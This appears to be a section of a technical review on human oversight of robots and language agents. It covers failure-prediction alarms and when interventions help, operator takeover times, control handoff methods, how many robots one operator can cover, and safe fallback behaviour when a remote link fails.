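An alarm may also cause the failure it was meant to prevent. The clearest evidence comes from language agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searches. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict at each step whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, higher than most of the robot monitors achieve on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

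On a set of questions that require several searches, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid its actions. A second agent lost two or three points at best, and a third stayed level. The balance between rescued failures and spoiled successes is the one that decided whether automatic backtracking helped π0.5. With r as the share of failures rescued and b as the share of successes spoiled, the intervention helps only when

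p > b / (r + b)

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating these shares in a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching the alarms on. In simulated household tasks that an agent failed 89% of the time, the pilot gave r = 12% and b = 56%. With those values, the intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, as this one did, and success rose by 2.8 points in the full test. For a robot that fails in 13.7% of rollouts, as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO-Plus, r has to be more than six times b for the intervention to help.

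Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because the corrections themselves were weak. Success rose by just 4 to 8 points even when the system intervened only in tasks that the agents were going to fail. In another test, undoing actions at random, as often as the predictor would have, left success at 49%, compared with 51% with the predictor and 57% with no intervention. Most of the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. This is a problem for robots, because the recoverability horizon favours early alarms, which have the least evidence behind them. Chen cites the result as a reason for blocking switches to the larger policy in the first fifth of a rollout.

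A language agent can undo a search without side effects, while a robot arm that backs off may knock something over. However, interruption itself seemed to disrupt some of these language agents, and it does not disrupt an arm that resumes its task.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a remedy by changing what the monitor learns to predict. Like *RESCUE*, their method returns to a saved moment and tries every available action: continuing, handing over to a stronger agent, or giving up. In the simulated household tasks, among moments with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% and giving up in 48%. A risk score can't distinguish these two kinds of moment, even if its probabilities are made more accurate, because both still fall in the same range.

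They then trained the same kind of model on the same inputs, but used how well the handover turned out as the training target instead of whether the agent failed. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where an unaided success is worth about 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger agent, a controller trained on the outcomes of each action handed over in 35% of tasks and succeeded in 45%, while a controller that relied on the risk of failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

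The gain was large in the household tasks, where the stronger agent could rescue many of the risky cases. It was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was asking the same model to check its work and answer again. A robot could learn from the same kind of data, because the *RESCUE* branches record what each response achieved from each state. However, none of those responses was a handoff to a person.

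## Whether a person can take over in time

A person takes longer to start helping than the emergency stops, fixed scripts and other policies in the replay experiments. The takeover delay in the timing condition is a single number, but it has four parts:

1. The operator notices the alarm and turns away from whatever they were doing.
2. They work out what the robot is holding, what has gone wrong and what will happen next.
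3. They reach the controls, which may mean picking up a stylus or putting on a glove and lining it up with the robot.
4. They make the first movement that helps.

The parts of a takeover can overlap, since an operator can pick up a stylus while still studying the camera picture. Published takeover times usually cover only some of these parts, so a time may be short just because timing started late.

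### Measured takeover times

The closest measurement for manipulation comes from a robot arm that tightens bolts on pipe clamps. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025), an operator supervised the arm from a screen and took over with a stylus that pushes back on the hand when the robot touches something. Over 20 trials, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to gain effective manual control after stopping the robot. Those times exclude how long it took to notice the fault. The same experienced operator did every trial and presumably expected the faults, because the researchers had staged them. A distracted remote operator would probably need longer.

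In the cup timeline, an operator has to be in control by second 6. If the takeover lasts 3 seconds, the alarm has to come by second 3. If it lasts 10 seconds, the alarm would have to come 4 seconds before the gripper closes on the cup. So an operator who needs 10 seconds can't save the cup unless the robot first puts it down.

The bolting robot could wait because nothing is lost when its arm stops beside a clamped bolt. The arm also yields when it meets resistance, which makes it safer to stop while touching something. In 40 tests with the tool and bolt misaligned, the yielding arm pressed with a peak force of about 50 newtons. A rigid arm reached 163 newtons, and its safety stop triggered every time.

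After taking control, the operator also needs time to fix the problem. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports that 16 participants took an average of 27.8 seconds to grasp a rock with a joystick, and 6.6 seconds with a mode that used their gaze to help direct the arm. When they also had to monitor something else, each rock took 8.7 seconds longer with the joystick and 2.0 seconds longer with gaze assistance. An operator who monitors other work while fixing the problem may therefore lose time after taking control as well as before.

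Researchers have studied takeovers far more in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way, so it includes the time taken to notice the request. One meta-analysis they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeovers, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Some drivers take much longer than these averages suggest.

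The driving studies also suggest that drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the situation, probably by reflex, but take longer to make their first deliberate action when there is more to understand. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do needed 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect its quality.

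Drivers have the wheel within reach, years of practice with it and a direct view of the road, while a remote robot operator sees through a camera and often uses a less familiar device. Drivers' average takeover times are therefore optimistic for a remote handoff, but they may be reasonable for someone standing beside the robot with the controls in hand.

Remote vessels are more like robots in one respect, because the operator has to understand a distant scene from screens. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A survey about merchant ships suggests that takeover takes minutes, including the walk to the controls. A ship's surroundings are more complicated than a cup on a table, so these figures probably overstate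 the delay for an attentive robot operator, but they are a better guide for one who has left the desk.

Christensen and colleagues assume that the operator will be slow to respond, so they have the vessel do something safe in the meantime. After an alert, a vision-language model either chooses one cautious short manoeuvre from a set of paths that the software has checked for open water, or has the vessel hold its position. The operator can override this with a joystick at any time. Models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. A boat in a harbour can wait ten seconds, but a robot arm with a slipping cup cannot, so the arm would need a hold that it can start without waiting for a large model.

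### Whose timing sets the standard

How early an operator steps in depends partly on experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience of AI and robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recorded run of each tunnel, in which the robot got stuck or made a poor choice at a preset point. They could intervene once, by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

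Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who gave the robot time to recover and intervened nearer the preset failure. Help from those two groups increased the area the robot covered compared with working alone, but help from novices did not increase it significantly. The experienced operators directed the robot away from trouble, while in one tunnel the less experienced participants sent it into the narrow passage where it was going to get stuck. Novices were nevertheless as confident as the experienced group, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, though eight of the 27 participants gave no usable rating.

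The study does not show that operators should wait in general. A robot stuck in a tunnel stays stuck, so waiting only loses time, and one experienced participant thought the robot would have corrected itself if they had waited longer. But if a cup is turning in the gripper and the operator waits, the robot will drop it. The study had only five experienced participants and involved no handling of objects.

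The choice of operators to record matters for any alarm that copies people's timing, as HG-DAgger's warning threshold does. If the team records novices, the alarm will come early and interrupt more rollouts that would have recovered. If it records experienced operators, the alarm will come later, when a novice may be unable to save a task that an expert could.

Zhu and colleagues, who studied late interventions in simulated driving, offer a simple model of this difference. A person steps in when

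sum of the policy's errors over the last w steps > α

An attentive supervisor has a low α and a distracted one has a high α, but the patient experts in the tunnels would also have a high α. Takeover times don't show whether a person was patient or inattentive, so a monitor that learns from an expert's log may also learn the expert's lapses.

The best time to take over for training can also differ from the best time to save the task, and could be too late in a real kitchen. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reports a simulated drawer-opening test in which an expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and the policy then trained on the same amount of expert data each time. Success after training was 42% when the expert took over immediately and 78% when they took over at step 80. When the expert takes over immediately, much of the data covers movements the policy may already do well. The result is consistent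 with the finding that late corrections teach less, because step 80 may still come before the serious error.

If the people who will answer the alarms take part in the replays, their results would be a better standard than anyone's habits, and the team could set the alarm early enough for the slower ones. The CSIRO participants would probably welcome this, since most of them, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help.

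### When the hand and the gripper don't match

An operator who reaches the controls in time can still drop the cup when control switches. Suppose the robot is holding the cup with its fingers 7 cm apart, while the operator's thumb and finger are resting 9 cm apart. If the software copies the operator's hand directly, the robot opens its fingers to 9 cm and drops the cup. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gesture jump.

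The operator could match the robot's pose before connecting, as Pagliara and colleagues' operator did when lining up the stylus with the tool. That is safe but uses up part of the takeover time. Li and colleagues' system, HandITL, copies only the change in the operator's hand since the switch:

robot's fingers now = robot's fingers at the switch + (operator's fingers now − operator's fingers at the switch)

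If the operator closes their fingers from 9 cm to 8.5 cm, the robot's target goes from 7 cm to 6.5 cm and the grip tightens. If the operator's fingers stay still, so do the robot's. The real system applies this rule to the line from the wrist to each of five fingertips. It then searches for the joint angles that fit best, while also favouring a firm pinch, keeping the fingers from colliding and avoiding sudden movements.

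HandITL has two modes for the arms. In a full takeover, the operator's movements dominate. In "copilot" mode, the policy keeps moving the arm and the system adds the operator's wrist movements as small corrections, which fade when the wrist stops.

Li and colleagues tested HandITL on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands. In the first test, the operator switched control three times while the robot held a drill or a bread clip. Direct copying often made the robot drop the object or release the drill's trigger. With the clip, HandITL cut the jump in the finger commands by 99.8%, and the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials. The second test measured how well two operators worked once they had control, over ten trials of each task.

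| Measure | Direct copying | HandITL |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing small parts, average time | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Repeated grasps over ten trials | 8 | 1 |
| Difference between the two operators' average times | 18.0 s | 5.6 s |
| Picking up a drill, average time | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
| Trials in which the drill's trigger worked | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The ten seconds saved on the small parts came from better grasps, not a faster takeover, because operators began these trials already in control. With this method, the operator's finger and the robot's no longer line up exactly, so operators, who had no sense of touch, sometimes needed a moment to find the drill's trigger. HandITL makes the last part of the delay safer and may remove the need to match poses first, but the operator still has to notice the alarm and understand the scene.

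### Sharing control throughout

The operator can avoid most of the takeover delay by never letting go of the controls. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built such a system for a robot arm that hangs in the air on a platform steadied by propellers, where a bad movement could wreck the hardware. The operator steers by moving a second arm, which pushes back on their hand. The robot uses a 3D sensor to estimate where its target is, and adds a force that guides the arm towards it:

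force on the robot = α × operator's force + (1 − α) × guiding force

α depends on the estimated uncertainty about the target's position. When the uncertainty is below a threshold, α is ½ and the two share control; above it, α is 1 and the guiding force disappears. Lee and colleagues gave α only these two values for simplicity and robustness, so control shifts in one step, although they describe the idea as regulating the level of autonomy.

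Under this formula, the switch suddenly changes the force on the robot by half the difference between the operator's force and the guiding force. If both push the same way with 10 newtons, nothing changes. If they push in opposite directions with 10 newtons each, the force on the robot jumps from 0 to 10 newtons. The step is largest when the operator was already resisting a bad estimate. Changing α gradually would soften the step but leave the bad guidance on for longer.

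The operator feels the guiding force through the second arm. A mixed-reality headset shows the camera picture, a 3D model of the scene, the current share of control and the robot's confidence. The operator can also change the share of control with a foot pedal.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control tried to grip the handle of an industrial valve. In the last two conditions, the researchers deliberately made the target estimate fail.

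| Condition | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Video on a monitor, no force feedback | 87% | 160 s |
| Force feedback and headset | 93% | 149 s |
| Force feedback, headset and guiding force | 100% | 62 s |
| Failed estimate, guiding force stays on | 40% | 335 s |
| Failed estimate, guiding force switches off | 100% | 78 s |

These results support switching the guidance off when the robot can't locate its target. They don't measure a takeover from a robot that was working alone, because the operator was steering throughout. The researchers also staged the failure, and when the guiding force stayed on, they imitated the failure by shaking that force ten times a second. A monitor may find a slow drift to the wrong place harder to detect than this shaking. Keeping somebody's hand on the controls removes the delay but gives up much of the benefit of a robot that works by itself.

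An operator can also learn by touch who has control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an assistance program sometimes took over one arm of a two-armed robot from the person steering it, and the handle in the operator's hand then moved in step with the robot. A pop-up message also announced the change, but participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they overlooked it. When they didn't notice that the assistance had started, minor struggles for control followed. The 30 participants did three tasks that required precise placement, which is when an operator has the least attention to spare for text.

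### Giving control back

The operator or the system also has to decide when the policy should resume. In HG-DAgger, the operator decides, but an operator in a hurry may hand back control before finishing the repair. ThriftyDAgger and AIM return control when the policy's proposed movement is close to the operator's. But the two movements may be close for the next few centimetres while the policy is still unable to finish the task. SPIRIT removes the guiding force when uncertainty rises above a threshold and restores it when uncertainty drops below the same threshold. If the uncertainty hovers around that value, control could switch back and forth. ThriftyDAgger avoids this by setting a stricter limit for returning control to the policy than for taking it away.

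Pagliara and colleagues split the decision into small steps. Their robot approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the tool, tightens, loosens the tool and moves away, and the operator checks the result of each step before the next one starts. If a fault occurs, the system returns to the last safe state, and the operator chooses whether to repeat the step or do it by hand. This suits a job with six known steps, but it calls the operator at every step, as fixed handoff points do. The operator judges the tightening by the measured torque and the camera picture, and Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge that a joint could pass both checks and still be faulty.

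After any of these decisions, the policy has to continue from a scene that a person arranged, ideally one that resembles its training data. The software should discard any movements left over from the action chunk that the operator interrupted, so that the policy acts on a new observation of the scene.

The robot's instruction may also be out of date, because the operator might have put the cup away and started on a plate while in control. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, trained a vision-language model to work out the new goal from the operator's movements. The model receives a few recent camera frames and a list of completed steps, and outputs the current action and the goal behind it. The system needs both because one action can serve several goals. Someone who picks up an apple may want to put it in a basket or hand it to a person. If the operator approves the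 proposed goal, π0.5, the model that controls the robot, continues from the middle of the task with that goal as its instruction.

Jia and colleagues tested this on five real tasks, with five trials of each task per model. Operators spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o proposed the goals, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The method took about 0.7 seconds per proposal, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 seconds for the other two models. Both comparisons are with models that also propose goals, so they don't measure how much time the method saves over an operator who simply says "put the apple in the basket". Even if the method saves no time over that, the approval step is valuable because the policy could otherwise resume with the wrong goal and carry it out without error.

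### What to put in the alarm

A well-designed alarm can shorten the first two parts of the delay. The overlooked pop-ups suggest that it should use sound or touch, or appear where the operator is already looking on the screen. To speed up understanding, it should show what the robot is holding, which step it was on, what seems to have gone wrong and whether it needs an answer or a takeover. It should also show the arm's full posture. In Pagliara and colleagues' 20 manual trials, the only failure came when the arm collided with itself. The display showed the arm's posture, but the operator was unaware of the danger.

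The most useful addition to the request would be how long the robot can safely wait. "Cup on the table, no hurry" and "cup slipping, about five seconds" call for different behaviour, and the operator can't always tell from a picture which one applies. Evidence from driving suggests that leaving out the time does harm whether the request comes early or late. In their driving review, Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and may ignore it. Too little time leads to overreactions.

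People also take over more slowly when they have more time, but not by much. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened the takeover by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. At that rate, 15 seconds of warning instead of 5 would add 2 to 3 seconds to the takeover and leave the driver with 7 to 8 more seconds to spare.

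Liang and colleagues propose calculating the warning as

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer added to the takeover time covers prediction errors and gives the driver time to act without panic. One comparison of driving studies found that the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and concluded that the buffer should be two to three times the takeover time. For the slowest takeover on the bolting robot, 10 seconds, this rule gives a total warning time of 30 to 40 seconds. The rule is only a rough guide because it comes from cars approaching a hazard at speed. But it shows how demanding a remote handoff is, since few robots could reliably hold a badly gripped cup in mid-air for 40 seconds.

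Designers would have to measure how long the robot can safely wait in each kind of hold, and some limits have nothing to do with the grip. A pan set down on a hot stove won't fall, but the food in it will burn. If nobody answers, the robot should move to a safer hold before the time runs out, even if that means giving up on the task, for instance by taking the pan off the heat with the meal half cooked.

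## How many robots one person can cover

The takeover times measured so far, such as 3 to 10 seconds on the bolting robot, assume that the operator is free when the alarm comes. An operator who covers several robots may be busy with another one, which adds a term to the timing condition:

alarm time + wait for a free operator + takeover delay ≤ recoverability horizon

Robot-gated handoffs save labour only if one person can cover several robots, so whether they are worthwhile depends largely on how long a robot has to wait for the operator.

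### The staffing arithmetic

Suppose each robot asks for help r times an hour, each request takes the operator m minutes, and the operator covers N robots. The operator is then busy for this share of the time:

r × m × N / 60

A robot that makes three requests an hour, at two minutes each, needs six minutes of help an hour. Ten robots would fill the operator's whole hour, but robots start having to wait at well below ten because the calls don't come evenly spaced. Two robots may call in the same minute and then none for a quarter of an hour, and the operator can't use the quiet time to answer calls that haven't come yet.

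The table below uses a textbook calculation for a mechanic who looks after several machines. It assumes that robots call the operator at random times, that most calls are short and a few are long, and that a robot stops working until the operator has dealt with its call.

| Robots | r × m × N / 60 | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait | Robots working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
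| 2 | 0.2 | 9% | 11 s | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 35% | 56 s | 4.4 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 59% | 2 min 11 s | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 73% | 3 min 28 s | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 84% | 5 min 16 s | 8.8 |

With five robots, the operator is free more than half the time, but about a third of the calls still have to wait. In the cup timeline, a remote operator who gets the alarm at second 2 needs all four seconds before the horizon, so the cup is lost if the call waits at all. About a third of the cups would be lost this way even with a perfect monitor. With twelve robots, the operator can answer 95% of calls immediately only if each robot needs no more than about 16 seconds of help an hour, or one two-minute request every seven hours.

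If robots can wait safely for the operator, waiting only reduces their working time, so one operator can cover more of them. But the gain from each added robot shrinks here too, and going from ten robots to twelve adds less than one robot's worth of work.

Fewer false alarms shorten the wait for every robot. The break-even false alarm rate omits this benefit because it counts losses for one robot at a time. Suppose half of the three calls an hour are false alarms that take as long to deal with as real ones. With five robots, a monitor that avoided these false alarms would cut the share of calls that come while the operator is busy from 35% to 19%. A budget for human time, like ThriftyDAgger's, also limits calls, but two robots can still call at once.

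Sharing operators also helps. When two operators share ten robots, both are busy for 22% of calls and the average wait is 19 seconds. When each covers five robots separately, the operator is busy for 35% of calls and the average wait is 56 seconds. This favors remote operators, who can share robots in different buildings. They could also answer the most urgent call first if each robot reports how long it can wait.

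### Two people and twelve robots

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, describe a system at Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervise twelve robots while collecting training data. They divide the work by skill:

- The floor operator walks among the robots, puts objects back after each attempt, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help.
- The teleoperator sits at a virtual-reality station and only steers. Learning to do this well often takes weeks or months, so the system spares this person any walking and tidying.

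A vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters can also trigger a takeover request. Its training examples of "help needed" are the camera images from when the floor operator pressed the key. Either signal makes the robot discard the rest of its action chunk and stand by while the software sends the robot's camera image to the teleoperator.

The model copies any delay in those key presses, and the floor operator has little time to watch each robot. If the operator divided their attention equally, each robot would get five minutes an hour, minus the time spent resetting objects.

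The robots ran π0.5 on four laboratory tasks. After each round of data collection, the team retrained the policy on the teleoperator's corrections and on useful stretches of the robots' own attempts that a separate model selected. The stirrer task had one round and the others had two. The last column below is an estimate based on the published success rates and execution times, assuming that all twelve robots do the same task without pausing.

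| Task | Success, before → after | Successes per hour, before → after | Failures per hour on twelve robots, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 | 129 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 | 56 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 | 23 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 | 149 |

These are large gains, but they don't show that two people are enough for twelve robots. The throughput figures equal the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts one robot could fit into an hour without a break. They leave out resets and any wait for the teleoperator. Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the robots called the teleoperator, how long each takeover took, how long a robot waited, or how accurate the takeover model was.

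The comparison policies also came from two people covering twelve robots, but they trained only on the corrections. Starting from the same policies and using the same number of corrections, they improved less, reaching 60% to 70% success in their last round. This comparison isolates the benefit of reusing the robots' own attempts. Measuring the benefit of the staffing would require a second team with a different ratio, such as one operator per robot.

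The estimated failure rates suggest that the arrangement is far from ready for ordinary work. If each rescue took a minute, the teleoperator could manage 60 an hour. The improved policies would fail more than twice that often on the refrigerator and stirrer tasks. On the microplate task, the teleoperator would be busy nearly all the time. Only the test tube task would leave the teleoperator much free time, and even there about a third of the calls would come while they were busy. Resets would lower these numbers by slowing the robots down, while false alarms would raise them. During training, the team can let some failures happen because it needs examples of them. A laboratory handling real samples would need fewer robots per person or a better policy.

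### Choosing what to ask

One person can also cover more robots when each request takes less time. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies*, Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues (2026) shorten requests by having the robot ask a person about one part of the problem instead of handing over control of the arm. Their robot picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. Separate modules name the food, find it in the image, choose a movement (skewer, scoop or twirl) and decide where the fork goes. The user can correct any module's output by speaking or tapping a tablet.

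The robot considers the modules one at a time and asks about a module only if

confidence in the person's answer − confidence in the module ≥ λ × cost of asking

A model that predicts the user's workload sets the penalty for asking, and λ sets how much that workload counts. Suppose λ is 1 and the person's answer is always right. If the penalty is 0.32, the average predicted in the feeding task, the robot asks when its confidence in the module is 0.68 or lower. If the person is busier and the penalty doubles to 0.64, the robot asks only when its confidence is 0.36 or lower.

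In the first of three studies, ten participants wore resistance bands that imitated limited mobility. They were most satisfied with this method, found it less demanding than a robot that asked about every module, and rated it more successful than one that never asked. A second study, with ten more people, used a food detector that was wrong 90% of the time but gave a confidence of 0.65. The method did better than a rule that asked about the least confident module, and it required less work from the user.

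Two people with severe mobility limitations, one with multiple sclerosis and the other with a spinal cord injury, then tried the system at home. Both were more satisfied with it than with either extreme. One found it frustrating to wait while the robot moved, and the waits were longer when the robot failed more often. A robot that asks for help too rarely can therefore also add to a person's burden.

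All three studies had one robot and one user, so no robot had to wait behind another. But Banerjee and colleagues let the penalty for asking for help change over time, and a fleet could use the same rule with a penalty that rises whenever other robots are waiting. A robot unsure which food to pick up would then try by itself while the operator dealt with another robot's slipping cup. The rule only suits problems the operator can solve with a short answer.

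### Remote operators in homes and workplaces

1X, a robotics company based in California, sells remote help with its home robot NEO. According to 1X's *NEO*, the robot works on its own by default, and owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes the expert as a 1X employee in the United States who sees through the robot's head cameras and steers with a virtual-reality headset. The owner chooses the time and has to give the expert access by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control.

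This handoff is scheduled before the chore begins, so it needs no alarm, and the company can spread bookings over the day to avoid a queue. But the expert can steer only one robot at a time and stays for the whole chore. In an early press test, with a person steering throughout, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. At that speed, 30 pieces of laundry would occupy an expert for an hour.

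The price limits how much of this help 1X can provide. 1X charges $20,000 for early delivery or $499 a month. If an expert's time cost the company $25 an hour, a hypothetical figure, a month's subscription would pay for about 20 hours, with nothing left to cover the robot itself. The business therefore depends on NEO learning chores quickly. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that a chore of more than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone. An opinion piece in The Robot Report proposes selling NEO openly as a platform for remote workers, with one person per working robot as the normal arrangement.

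The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) also starts with one person per robot in factories. An operator controls its humanoid, AIR, from the first shift, and the robot learns from recordings of this work until it can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator then stays available for unfamiliar cases.

To work out the staffing for such a robot, a buyer would need to know how often it calls for help, how long each call takes and how many robots each operator covers. Companies usually advertise other figures. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that its humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a warehouse in Georgia, but that total could include many interventions or almost none. Embodied AI reports 98% reliability on a cable-handling job. If the robot handled a cable every 30 seconds, it would fail 2.4 times an hour. If one operator covered six such robots and spent two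 minutes on each failure, the operator would already be busy for 36% of the calls. OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not specified which of NEO's functions will work fully autonomously, so nobody outside the company can begin the calculation for NEO.

Robot demonstrations don't always disclose that a person is helping to control the robot. SMARTmania reports that people remotely controlled part of the work when Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, and that Elon Musk didn't mention this on stage. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one had partial labels, and five didn't say how the robot was controlled. Token Runner couldn't check the last one. Without a label, viewers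 can't tell whether a person was steering.

The number of robots one person can watch does not show how many that person can help. *From the stage to the shop floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that a booth at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 had a wall of more than 30 screens with live pictures of robots at work in different Chinese cities. One person could look at all of these screens but could steer only one robot at a time.

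### When nobody can be reached

At the same conference, a humanoid robot reportedly lost its remote connection during a demonstration. It fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes the engineers as struggling to power it down. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, adds that staff held the robot down by force instead of using a remote shutdown or an emergency stop.

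There is little evidence about the cause. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) relies on unnamed reports and an online video, and neither it nor NDTV names the manufacturer. A fault in the robot's balance software could look the same on video as a remote failure.

A robot that depends on a remote person for safety has no protection when the connection fails, so it needs a safe behaviour that runs on its own computer and starts without a command. This behaviour can start when the robot has gone a set time without a new command. The time limit has to be short, because the robot may keep repeating its last command until the time runs out.

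The right response to a lost control signal depends on what the robot is doing. Báo Lâm Đồng suggests that robots should lock their joints or cut the power. But cutting the power would make a standing humanoid collapse, and locking the joints mid-pour would have the same drawback as a protective stop. A humanoid might first need to kneel, and a pouring arm might first need to tip its jug upright.

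HELP treats short and long interruptions differently. If a few of the teleoperator's commands go missing, the policy fills the gap with movements that fit the commands before and after it, because stopping or repeating an old command could disturb the task. The robot always carries out a fresh command when one arrives. After a longer interruption, the software blocks the policy's movements and the robot holds its pose until the person regains direct control. The time limit matters because the policy filling the gap is the same one that needed help.

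A robot can use the same fallback when its operator is busy with another robot. Designers can test this by leaving its calls for help unanswered at each step of the task and checking whether it reaches a safe hold by itself.
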